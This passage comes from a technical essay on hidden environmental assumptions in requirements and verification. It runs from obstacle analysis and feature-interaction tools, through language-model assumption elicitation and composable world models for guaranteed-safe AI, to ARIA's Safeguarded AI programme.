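- E and O are consistent

The obstacle has to defeat the requirement, and it has to be possible as far as the engineers know.

For the home burglar alarm, R is that the system calls the police only if there is a break-in. The proof of R had three links, and an analyst can negate each in turn to find how a call could happen without a break-in. The system could call without a signal, the sensor could send a signal without movement, or something other than a burglar could move. People who know the house can explain these cases more easily than they can answer "what could go wrong?". They might suggest a faulty wire for the first, a failing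 sensor for the second, and a fan, a cat or a curtain for the third. The analyst then estimates how likely and how serious each obstacle is and chooses a remedy, as van Lamsweerde did for the air conditioning that released the handbrake.

A set of obstacles is complete if the requirement follows once they are all absent:

E, ¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ ⊢ R

The three negated links pass this test, but the fan, the cat and the curtain pass only if E also includes the statement that nothing else in the house can move.

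DeVries (2017), in *Using Formal Analysis and Search-based Techniques*, automates a similar search with a program called Ares. Engineers often break a large requirement into smaller ones that should together guarantee it. Ares looks for values of the system's variables that satisfy all the smaller requirements but not the large one. For example, engineers might replace the requirement that a car stop with a requirement to apply the brakes. If full throttle can overpower the brakes, they also need a requirement to release the throttle.

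DeVries applied Ares to a model of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car in front. The method is designed to find a counterexample whenever the model contains one, and a second program searches for varied ones so engineers don't see the same problem repeatedly. But engineers still write the domain properties by hand, and if the model has no variable for ice, the search cannot find that braking fails on an icy road.

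### Using stated knowledge to rule interactions out

In 2018, Millet, Day and Joyce, in *Morse*, took the opposite approach and looked for reasons why features will not interact. Domain experts write short sentences of two kinds, stating when a feature is relevant and when it influences something. Two of their sentences about a car are, in effect:

- The reverse assistant influences the brakes when the car is in reverse at 10 to 25 km/h.
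- Collision avoidance influences the brakes when the car is in drive above 25 km/h.

A car cannot be in both gears at once, so these two features never influence the brakes together and engineers don't need to test the pair. A feature that pulls over for emergency vehicles can brake at any speed in drive, so engineers have to check it against collision avoidance. The program, also called Morse, follows chains of influence, such as from the brakes to the car's speed, and uses a solver to find which conditions can hold at the same time.

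Millet and colleagues tested Morse on seven car features that another researcher had already analysed. That researcher had checked 22 pairs with a model checker (a program that explores every state of a model) and found four that interacted. Morse reduced the 22 checks to six, which still covered all four interactions. The experts' sentences are also much shorter than the detailed models that the earlier analysis needed.

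The reduction is safe only if the sentences mention every influence, because Morse, like the closure axioms for the staircase lamp, treats its list as complete. Millet and colleagues point this out and distinguish harmless omissions from dangerous ones. If an expert forgets a condition, engineers run an unnecessary check, but a forgotten influence can lead Morse to rule out a real interaction. For example, without a sentence saying that the fan influences movement, Morse would rule out an interaction between the fan and the burglar alarm.

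Their second example, the 1993 crash of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw, is weaker evidence. Morse picked out a combination of wind, rain, brakes, spoilers and reverse thrusters for examination from 20 sentences. But Millet and colleagues wrote those sentences after investigators had explained the crash, and one of the conditions is "false indication on landing".

### Asking a language model

None of these programs can introduce a term that the model lacks, but people can. Language models can too, because they learn from text about cats and icy roads as well as alarms and brakes.

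Models leave out far fewer assumptions when the prompt asks for them. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, gave three models descriptions of 164 small Python functions and asked for formal specifications. One function, for example, finds the largest prime factor of a number and is intended only for non-prime numbers greater than 1. When the prompt asked only for postconditions, 76% to 82% of the specifications allowed inputs that the function's author had not intended. This fell to 10% to 12% when the prompt also asked for preconditions, which are assumptions about the caller. In 104 of the functions, the author had not declared the input types, so some of the improvement may come merely from stating them.

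*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) has the model list its assumptions along with the code it writes. A typical prompt asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. In a seven-line answer, one model assumed that exactly one such pair exists, that the user wants the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves, and that the code should return an empty list if there is no pair. Wu collected 676 unstated assumptions in 180 tasks, with at least two in every task. Some are design choices, such as how to search the list, but 86% of the tasks contained at least one assumption about the inputs.

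The best combination of models found these assumptions with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of reported assumptions that are right with the share of real assumptions that were found, and a perfect score is 1. The best score fell to 0.66 when Wu counted a match only if the description named the same decision as the reference answer. The models' output is useful for a reviewer, but it leaves out too many assumptions to serve as a complete list.

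In *HiddenLens*, Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026) report an F1 of 0.79 for finding hidden assumptions in written requirements, against 0.62 for a plain prompt. This is weak evidence because, by their description, a language model produced the reference answers, so the score may partly measure agreement between two models. HiddenLens also starts from words that look underspecified, such as "quickly", and looks for the assumptions behind them, so it may miss assumptions in requirements with no obviously vague word, such as "Call the police when the sensor detects movement".

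In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models that interviewed users uncovered a moderate share of the users' unspoken requirements about content and interaction, but almost all of the models uncovered less than 1% of those about visual style. These missing requirements are gaps in R, so no list of facts about the environment would fill them.

### Whether the formal version means what the user meant

A formal assumption or requirement can also be wrong. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term to mean translating what a user wants into statements that a program can check, and argues that only the user can finally say whether a translation is right. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear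 twice, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. The correction replaced "if" with "if and only if", the same change that closure made to the premises of the burglar alarm.

Lahiri describes two encouraging results. Model-written postconditions caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. The second result comes from TiCoder, which generates several programs from one request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method lets users answer questions about examples instead of reading formulas.

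In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) measured the errors that occur without such a check. Language models translated the requirements of four hardware designs into formal properties, and 44 of 98 translations matched the intended meaning. Accepting a requirement whenever the properties the model wrote for it passed would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%.

One of these errors was an assumption. The specification of a queue prohibited a producer from adding data while the queue was full. A model turned this rule into an assumption about the producer. This seems reasonable, but the resulting properties did not cover a queue that receives data when full, so they missed faults there. Every added assumption reduces the range of situations in which the component must be shown to work correctly. Engineers who add as many assumptions as possible can end up with a proof that covers hardly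 any of the situations they care about.

Shashank's remedy resembles TiCoder's. Two models translate the same requirement separately, and a program looks for a behaviour that one translation accepts and the other rejects. All 45 disagreements in the hardware study revealed a real error. Agreement was less reliable, since the models were wrong in two of the 11 cases where they agreed. In nine of ten programming tasks with a planted conflict, three models resolved the conflict the same way. One task was to show the last four digits of a card number but never more than a quarter of its digits, which is impossible if the number has fewer than 16 digits. All three models followed the one-quarter limit.

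With this comparison and several other checks, the method certified none of the hardware violations, but on the correct reference designs it accepted only 31 of 104 translations without human review. All the models came from one company and Shashank had planted most of the defects, so the exact rates may not carry over to other projects. The repeated agreement is still a reason not to treat a unanimous list of assumptions from three similar models as complete.

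### Complete for the model, incomplete for the house

Several of these methods are complete only relative to the vocabulary they use. The weakest assumption accounts for every possible order of arming, disarming and starting the fan. Ares, within its limits, searches every value of the variables it has, and Morse covers every influence the experts listed. A program can often achieve this kind of completeness. Completeness about the world would require a vocabulary with a term for everything that could affect the requirement.

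The invented alarm shows the difference even without cats. Its weakest assumption allows the fan to start while the alarm is off. Suppose the owner starts the fan, leaves it running, arms the alarm and goes out. When the delay ends, a real sensor would detect the turning blades and set off a false alarm. The model misses this because it records when the fan starts but not whether it is still running. The assumption was calculated correctly for the model, but it doesn't prevent the false alarm in a real house.

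Adding the missing term repairs this case, but such repairs may never end. According to Jackson, there is no fixed limit to the considerations that might bear on a statement about the environment, so any general statement may have "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases". McCarthy had already named this the qualification problem, and the page torn out of the phone book is an example of it.

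Jackson thinks computers are different. Engineers have built them carefully enough that a programmer can rely on the manual when it says that an instruction copies one register to another. Events at the interface are similarly clear. The keyboard's circuits were designed to settle whether somebody hit a particular key, so we don't argue about that as we may about whether one car hit another. For the environment beyond the interface, Jackson recommends choosing a few basic terms that people can recognise reliably and defining everything else from them. "Male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define every family relationship. "Flight" is a worse basic term for an airline's software, since people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight. Good basic terms make assumptions easier to check, but they do not limit the exceptions.

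An assumption can be stated without listing its exceptions, though. "Only burglars cause movement while the alarm is armed" rules out fans, cats and escaped balloons, as well as things the writer never thought of. The qualification problem affects the next step, when an installer has to decide whether the assumption is true of a particular house and can check it only against the moving things that come to mind.

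Choosing an assumption involves a trade-off between covering everything and telling people what to look for. The sentence S₁ → R₁, that the requirement holds if the component behaves as specified, is a complete assumption for any component, but it gives an installer nothing to check. "The ceiling fan is off" is easy to check but doesn't cover the cat. The sentence about burglars is somewhere between the two, as most useful assumptions probably are.

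### Two plug-ins and one blog post

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that for some components no wording is satisfactory. Their example uses two plug-ins that extend WordPress, a program for publishing blogs. One replaces "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plug-in runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, leaving "[:weather" followed by a smiley, which the weather plug-in doesn't recognise.

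The weather plug-in's developers could have documented their assumption that no other plug-in has changed the post, but if every plug-in assumed that, no two could work on the same post. If they had instead allowed for any change by other plug-ins, they could have promised nothing, because another plug-in might have deleted the tag. Kästner and colleagues agree that anyone who knew about both plug-ins could have foreseen the problem, but they argue that a plug-in's developers can't consider every combination with plug-ins they have never heard of.

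This is the strongest objection to the idea that better-stated assumptions would prevent interaction failures, but there are more than these two choices. The weather plug-in could assume that the text between "[:" and ":]" is unchanged and that everything else in the post may be different. It would then work as promised alongside most other plug-ins. This is close to the weakest assumption under which it can work, and testing the smiley plug-in would show that the smiley plug-in violates it.

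The objection does show that somebody has to make the other authors respect such an assumption. The smiley plug-in's authors cannot look up every tag that anyone might invent. WordPress could reserve square brackets for tags, and each author could then check one plug-in against one rule. With 50 plug-ins, that would take 50 checks instead of the 1,225 needed to check every pair. But the platform's designers would then have to foresee what plug-ins will need, and nobody could use square brackets for anything else.

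The physical world is harder because it has no such designers. Kästner and colleagues describe a house with a heater, a ceiling fan and a motorised window, where warm air from the heater passes the fan and leaves through the window. To specify how each device affects the temperature, an engineer would have to know the house's aerodynamics and layout and what the other devices do, and even then could only reason about the house as a whole. Kästner and colleagues report that Jackson said at a seminar that "the physical world has no compositionality".

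The remark is too strong if taken literally. An electrician can connect a power supply to a sensor and predict the result if the wires are the only important connection between them. People have designed fuses, shielding and standard voltages to make this true. Kästner and colleagues observe that dividing systems into parts works most of the time, although everyone involved knows the simplifications are not quite true. The remark is a fair warning about parts of the world that nobody has arranged this way, such as the air in a living room.

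When components learn from data, there may be no specification to start from. Kästner and colleagues discuss a program that writes captions for pictures, in which one model detects objects, another composes sentences and a third picks the best sentence. For one picture the program chose "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse and included a person who was not there. It is hard to say which model was at fault, because nobody had specified what the second model could expect from the first.

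### What the remedies cost

Engineers can make cautious assumptions about whole classes of neighbours, as Jones's rely conditions do, instead of trying to predict each one. The weather plug-in, for instance, could tolerate any change outside its tags. But cautious assumptions often lead to a weaker guarantee, as they did for the program that searches a set for its smallest number. Similarly, if the designers of a burglar alarm assumed that anything might move at any time, they could not guarantee that it would avoid false alarms. If engineers allow for too much, the results become "overly pessimistic", as Giannakopoulou and colleagues warn, and the engineers reject components that would have worked.

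Isolation is another approach. WordPress lets plug-ins change particular parts of a page, such as the post or the links in the header, so plug-ins that work on different parts don't interfere. Android stops apps from accessing each other's files and screen output. But components often need to work together, so designers have to provide channels between them and control what passes through. The components can then interact again through those channels. Isolation also doesn't help when two plug-ins both have to change the post. For physical devices it is expensive, and sometimes impossible, as when the fan and the movement sensor are both for the living room.

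Designers can also accept that conflicts will happen and choose a default rule for resolving them. In a self-driving car, cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each give a different speed, and the car can always take the lowest. When several Android apps could open a video, the phone asks the user. Such a rule covers features that nobody has written yet. But it usually suits only one kind of conflict, so designers need a different rule for room temperature than for speed. The overridden feature also fails to meet its own specification, as with the voice mail service that a higher-priority feature overrode. A default rule also rests on an assumption, such as that the lowest speed is the safest, which is usually true but perhaps not with a lorry close behind. Asking the user works only if the user knows the answer and has time to give it.

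Finally, a program can monitor assumptions while the system is running. For the invented alarm, it would check whether the fan starts between arming and disarming. DeVries generates monitoring code from requirements, to detect when the smaller requirements hold but the large one fails, and set up trials with an experimental autonomous car. Because such a monitor checks the requirement itself, it can detect failures whose cause nobody had listed, but only after the requirement has failed.

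A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure. The lift's floor sensor could not reveal the effect of the new brake, so a monitor would need another instrument. Designers also have to decide what the system should do when an assumption fails. If the alarm ignores its sensor while the fan is running, a burglar can walk in unnoticed, but if it stops the fan, the house gets hot. The software on Ariane 5 detected the overflow, but the specified response was to shut down the guidance unit.

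## World-model components that declare their assumptions

To prove that an AI system will act safely in a hospital or on a road, engineers need a much larger E than the lift controller's, because safety depends on how patients, drivers and equipment respond to the system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose writing this E as a mathematical model and proving safety against it. In their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three things:

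- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't

They argue that testing cannot replace a world model. If a self-driving car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same. Once human drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. A world model can include this change if somebody thinks of it.

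### Safe relative to a model

A safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a model of the human body omits an interaction between two drugs, a verifier can prove that a dosing system is safe even though the system could poison a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. They also want the model to represent where each of its parts applies and how uncertain it is.

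One way to overestimate is to describe people by the set of things they might do, without probabilities, and have the verifier check every member of the set. (Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, in contrast to Bayesian uncertainty, which includes them.) For example, a model of a house could allow the occupants to open any window at any time. A proof, if one exists, would then cover every pattern of open windows.

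When engineers know how unreliable a model is, they can calculate the effect on the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. However, a modeller who has never thought of drug interactions will not have allowed for them when estimating ε.

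One objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is true of assumptions written as variables or conditions. But a model can also contain an assumption as a bare number, such as a heat loss or a driver's reaction time, which readers will easily mistake for a measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. That may be right, but people might not be able to read and check the AI's own model.

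### Parts that many models share

Large world models will probably consist of reusable parts, as large programs do, because no single team knows enough to write a whole one and few would have the resources to start again for each project. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using approximate models as components of other models, much as physicists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the British research agency ARIA already funds a team that has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

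Reusing models also spreads their hidden assumptions. Suppose 200 buildings use the same model of a heated room, and each building's safety case contains three proofs based on it. If a constant in the model is wrong, all 600 proofs depend on it, and rechecking them would still confirm every one. The failures would also tend to happen together, for instance when a city subsidises new ventilation, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units failed together because they ran the same software. However, whoever finds the error only has to correct it once and can then rerun the 600 proofs, provided there is a record of which buildings use the model.

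Components that learn from data can contain assumptions that no one chose. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that current learned models are good at prediction but often leave operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints outside the model. Zou also stresses the difference between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen if someone changed the conditions. For example, a neural network trained on three winters of data from a building without ventilation would learn the building's pattern of heat loss, and its forecasts might be excellent until the owner installed a fan that changed the pattern.

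Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives a similar example from a warehouse. A delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot's world model predicts that it is safe. Delgrange proposes that every learned part carry an explicit measure of its reliability, which the robot updates as it gathers data, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

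### A heated room and its declaration

An invented component shows what else a part might need to declare. It models a room with a 1.5 kW heater that runs all the time. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, at *k* kilowatts per degree. The temperature settles where the loss equals the heater's output. If it is 5 °C outside, this means 1.5 = *k*(T − 5), or

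T = 5 + 1.5/*k*

With the windows shut, *k* is 0.1 and the room reaches 20 °C. The room must reach at least 18 °C, so *k* can be at most 1.5/13, or about 0.115.

The seven entries in the table below combine what researchers want from world models with what was missing in the failures described earlier. No existing standard requires all seven.

| What a component declares | Entry for the heated room |
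|---|---|
| Variables it reads and sets | Reads the outdoor temperature, the heater's power and *k*; sets the room temperature |
| What it claims to leave unchanged | *k*, and everything outside the room |
| Validity range | Outdoor temperatures from −10 to 15 °C, in a single room with its doors shut |
| Assumed behaviour of other components | Nothing raises *k* above 0.115 |
| Error bounds | The predicted temperature is within 0.5 °C of the real one |
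| Supporting evidence | Measurements, with the rooms and dates |
| Run-time check | Compare the measured temperature with the predicted one every minute |

The entries depend on each other. If the prediction can be 0.5 °C too high, it must be 18.5 °C to guarantee an actual temperature of 18 °C, which lowers the limit on *k* to about 0.111.

The validity range is easy to confuse with the assumptions about other components. At −10 °C outside, the equation correctly predicts an indoor temperature of 5 °C, so the model is valid even though the requirement fails. At 5 °C outside with a door open to an unheated hall, the equation may be wrong, which would make its prediction unreliable even if it is above 18 °C.

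Even the entry that looks safest, the claim to leave *k* unchanged, would fail on a 15 °C day. The heater would take the room to 30 °C, and somebody would open a window, which changes *k*. This is an example of Jackson's warning that new machines change people's habits.

A fixed limit on *k* is also stricter than necessary on mild days. The weakest assumption for this requirement involves both variables:

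T_out + 1.5/*k* ≥ 18

where T_out is the outdoor temperature. On a 12 °C day it allows *k* to be as high as 0.25, which the table's entry would reject. An engineer who publishes the formula instead of the limit makes the component usable in more buildings.

### Frames and interfaces in simulation practice

Simulation builders have declared some of these things for decades. In the 1970s Bernard Zeigler, a founder of the theory of simulation, introduced the experimental frame, which specifies the conditions under which someone observes or experiments with a system. A model can be valid in one frame and invalid in another, so its validity can be judged only relative to a frame. The frame can itself be software. A generator supplies the model's inputs, a transducer turns the model's outputs into the results the experimenter wants, and an acceptor checks that the experimental conditions hold.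 The acceptor resembles the last entry in the table.

Later researchers, including Joachim Denil and Hans Vangheluwe, developed validity frames, which are attached to a model and specify the conditions under which its predictions are good enough for a given purpose and how to test this. Validity frames correspond to the validity range, the error bounds and part of the evidence.

Two widely used standards cover the first entry. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) lets engineers exchange models between simulation programs, often in compiled form. Each model comes with a file that lists its variables, marks them as inputs, outputs or parameters, and can give their units, minimums and maximums. A modeller who treats *k* as a parameter can list it there with a maximum of 0.115. If *k* is instead a constant inside the compiled program, the file does not have to list it, and the heat loss can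 remain hidden.

Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems, handles some interactions better than a list of variables does. Its components meet at connectors, and a heat connector carries a temperature and a heat flow. Connecting two components makes their temperatures equal at that point and makes their flows add up to zero. If a ventilation model has a heat connector and an engineer attaches it to the air in the room, the simulation adds the heat lost through ventilation to the room's existing heat loss. The people who wrote the two models don't need to know about each other's work. The engineer still has to draw the connection, and a proof about the room alone does not update when the simulation does.

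Neither FMI nor Modelica has a standard entry for what a component leaves unchanged. ARIA judged in 2024 that Modelica and similar schemes could not adequately express probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about the neural networks that control them.

### Adding ventilation

Now another firm supplies a ventilation component that may raise *k* from 0.1 to as much as 0.3. At 0.3 the room settles at 5 + 1.5/0.3 = 10 °C.

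If the heating component declares its limit, the verifier checks whether the ventilation component's guarantee, *k* ≤ 0.3, implies the heating component's assumption, *k* ≤ 0.115. It does not, so the check fails, and the verifier can return *k* = 0.3 and 10 °C as a counterexample. Engineers could then restrict the ventilation or fit a heater of at least 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 kW.

If the modeller instead writes *k* = 0.1 as a constant inside the heating component, the verifier calculates 5 + 1.5/0.1 = 20, which is more than 18, and certifies the building. The combined model contains two heat losses for the same room, a constant of 0.1 in one part and a variable that reaches 0.3 in the other, and nothing connects them. The proof is correct for this model, but when the heat loss reaches 0.3, the temperature in the actual room is 5 + 1.5/0.3 = 10 °C.

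Declaring *k* is not quite enough, because the ventilation firm probably describes its product by airflow, in cubic metres an hour, so somebody also has to supply the law that connects the two. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so each cubic metre an hour adds roughly 0.00034 to *k*. An airflow of 600 cubic metres an hour raises *k* to 0.3, but the heating component's limit allows only about 45 cubic metres an hour. Stating the limit as an airflow, rather than as 0.115 kilowatts per degree, lets an installer check it against a ventilation unit's data sheet.

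The modeller can also decide what a component does outside its validity range. A simulation normally keeps calculating and returns a number that looks as precise as any other. For proofs, it would be safer for the component to allow every physically possible temperature once an input leaves the range. The verifier could then no longer prove that the room reaches 18 °C, and the engineers would have to find out why. This is the overestimation that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, applied to one component. It does not help with a hidden constant, because a hidden constant has no validity range.

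### Composing proofs of stability

A steady temperature matters only if the room settles there. Engineers prove that it does with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system settles, roughly like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function for a large system is hard, so it would help to find one for each part and combine them.

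Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove when this works. They begin with a simpler kind of proof, for a Moore machine, which is a device with a state *s*, an input *i*, a rule *u* that gives the next state, and a rule *v* that gives the output. Let φ describe the safe states, α the assumption about the input and γ the guarantee about the output. The machine has a certificate if

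φ(*s*) ∧ α(*i*) ⇒ φ(*u*(*s*, *i*))

φ(*s*) ⇒ γ(*v*(*s*))

From a safe state, an acceptable input leads to another safe state, and every safe state produces an acceptable output.

The wiring between machines needs a certificate too. It must show that the parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole, and that those guarantees, combined with what the whole assumes about the outside world, imply every part's assumption. If all the parts and the wiring have certificates, so does the whole. This holds even when two machines depend on each other, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state, so the proof can use the same kind of induction as Abadi and Lamport's. As with the power supply and the sensor, the argument doesn't apply if one of the machines starts outside its safe states.

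A second rule transfers a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one if a map from the detailed model to the simple one reproduces the detailed model's behaviour. The stability version of the rule requires the map to fit the equations exactly. A model with one temperature for the whole room seldom exactly matches a model with separate temperatures for air, walls and furniture, so in practice engineers would also need an error bound.

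For stability, certificates contain quantities instead of yes-or-no conditions. Let *x* be the distance of a system from its resting point and *a* the disturbance it receives. A Lyapunov function L then has to satisfy a condition of the form

rate of change of L ≤ α(*a*) − κ(L)

where α and κ are zero at zero and positive elsewhere, and κ increases without limit. If nothing disturbs the system, L falls until it reaches zero. A steady disturbance can keep L up, but only to the level at which κ(L) equals α(*a*).

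The heated room satisfies this. Suppose that warming it by one degree takes 0.5 kilowatt-hours. Let *x* be how far the room is from 20 °C and *a* how far the outdoor temperature is from 5 °C. The temperature changes at a rate of −0.2(*x* − *a*) degrees an hour, and if L is *x*², a line of algebra gives

rate of change of L ≤ 0.2*a*² − 0.2*x*²

So whenever the room is further from 20 °C than the outdoor temperature is from 5 °C, the room moves back towards 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature stays within two degrees of 5 °C, the room ends up within about two degrees of 20 °C.

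Connecting two systems reduces the rate at which their Lyapunov functions fall. Capucci and Myers track this reduction with a function they call the slack. In the simplest case, the slack is a fraction λ, and the Lyapunov function L of an undisturbed system falls at a rate of at least (1 − λ)L. The slacks of the parts and the connection add up, and their total has to stay below 1.

For example, a boiler's water temperature can disturb a room. With invented slacks of 0.2 for the boiler, 0.3 for the room and 0.4 for the connection, the total is 0.9 and the combined system has a certificate. If the connection's slack is 0.6 instead, the total is 1.1 and the check fails.

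A system that fails this check may still be stable. If the engineer multiplies the boiler's Lyapunov function by ten, the same disturbance counts for a tenth as much relative to it, so the connection needs only 0.06 and the total falls to 0.56. The rescaling also loosens the bound on how far the room may stray when something disturbs the boiler. This works for systems connected in a row, which control theorists already knew to be stable if each part is. In a loop, rescaling reduces what one connection needs but increases what another needs, so some loops will fail the check whichever functions the engineer chooses.

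The theorem gives engineers a certificate for the whole system without a new search over it, provided they have found the Lyapunov functions of the parts and connect the parts at matching resting points. The ventilation can violate the second condition. With *k* fixed at 0.3, the room is still stable and settles faster than before, but it settles at 10 °C. If the room's model lists *k* as an input with a resting value of 0.1, a ventilation unit that normally holds *k* at 0.3 does not match, so the theorem does not apply. If the model hides *k* as a constant, the theorem still applies to the model, but the model no longer describes the room.

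Capucci and Myers describe their work as abstract algebra and leave practical implementations for later. They also want to extend it from conditions on states to conditions on whole histories, and to systems that involve chance, which most models of hospitals or traffic would need.

### Checking a model against observations

Since a declaration may be incomplete, Dalrymple and colleagues want engineers to be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model while the system runs. In their self-driving car example, monitors check whether the assumptions about road conditions still hold. If an assumption fails, the car takes a backup action and keeps to a smaller set of safety rules, whose proof assumes less about the surroundings.

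In the heated room, the monitor needs only a thermometer and the model's own prediction. Suppose the room is at 20 °C when the ventilation starts and raises *k* to 0.3. The room now loses 4.5 kW and gains 1.5 kW, so it begins to cool at 6 °C an hour, while the model with *k* = 0.1 predicts no change. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction error exceeds the declared bound of 0.5 °C, which happens after about 5 minutes. The room falls below 18 °C after about 22 minutes, so the alarm gives about 17 minutes' warning.

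Like DeVries's monitors, this one can detect a problem whose cause nobody had listed. It can also rule out some causes. If the heater had failed and *k* were still 0.1, the room would cool at only 3 °C an hour at first. But an open window could produce the same readings as the ventilation, so the building would need a response that suits both.

The warehouse robot is in a worse position because its model of the shortcut agrees with everything it observes until a forklift appears, and by then a warning may be too late. Delgrange therefore wants the verifier to act on a lack of data as well as on surprising data. One method he discusses keeps every world model consistent with the data so far and accepts a new plan only if it is an improvement under all of them. If the robot has never seen the shortcut at a busy time, a model with forklifts in it is still consistent with the data, so the robot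 stays out. This protection fails if no model in the set has a variable for forklifts.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, funds tools for building and checking world models. The original plan included specialised AI systems that would use the tools. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, directed the programme at the time. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that ARIA dropped the specialised systems because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

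In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's current director, sets out its revised plan as of May 2026. The £18 million meant for training AI went to the tools instead. The programme had also hoped for an international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper, but Ammann considers a timely agreement less likely than before.

The central tool is a modelling substrate, a common mathematical language for expressing more specialised ones. Engineers describe a power station with differential equations, a queue with a Markov process and a control program with an automaton, and a model of a power grid may need all three. The substrate should let them combine such parts and represent uncertainty both with and without probabilities. Ammann compares this ambition to that of the 1970 relational model, the basis of most modern databases.

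A database would store the models together with their specifications and proofs, and would accept some changes only with a proof attached. When two people's changes conflict, it would identify the constraint they violate. If the heating component had declared its limit on *k*, an engineer adding the ventilation would learn of the problem at this point. Ammann notes that a stored theorem is guaranteed true only if the checker and its axioms are sound. With *k* = 0.1 among the axioms, the theorem that the room reaches 18 °C would stay in the database after the ventilation was added.

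The thesis is frank about where this leaves people. As AI agents write more of the proofs and a small program checks them, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People can stop reading proofs, but they have to read more carefully what the proofs assume. Ammann wants tools that help with this in several ways:

- interviewing stakeholders about their goals and assumptions, including knowledge that nobody has written down or that several parties hold between them
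- showing reviewers hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples
- checking during operation whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model

She also raises a problem that every reused component has. Somebody who receives a proof from another company needs a good reason to believe that it is about the system they have. The lift controller's proof, for example, was about a lift without the new brake.

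### What exists in late 2026

Proofs about software have become much easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This supports Ammann's view of where the difficulty is moving, because writing proofs about a library does not establish what its users rely on.

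ARIA's theorists have published mathematics such as Capucci and Myers' composition rules. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams aim to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. Some teams have finished and others are still working. In May, ARIA had committed all of the money for tools but not all of the money for applications. It plans to release the toolkit as open source.

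The tools for finding hidden assumptions are at an earlier stage. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* describes a company in the programme that is studying how people and AI agents can write, elicit and audit world models together. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, not a working system. No public library of world-model components appears to include all seven declarations in the table, and nobody seems to have measured whether they would reduce failures.

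The programme's first large tests will be in cybersecurity. Under the call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding pages, teams are to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result. A successful attack on a correctly proved property would expose a false premise or a property stated too weakly, so the attacks test the documents that people now have to trust. The models of energy grids, hospitals and supply chains that Ammann hopes to reach later will contain many more numbers like *k*.
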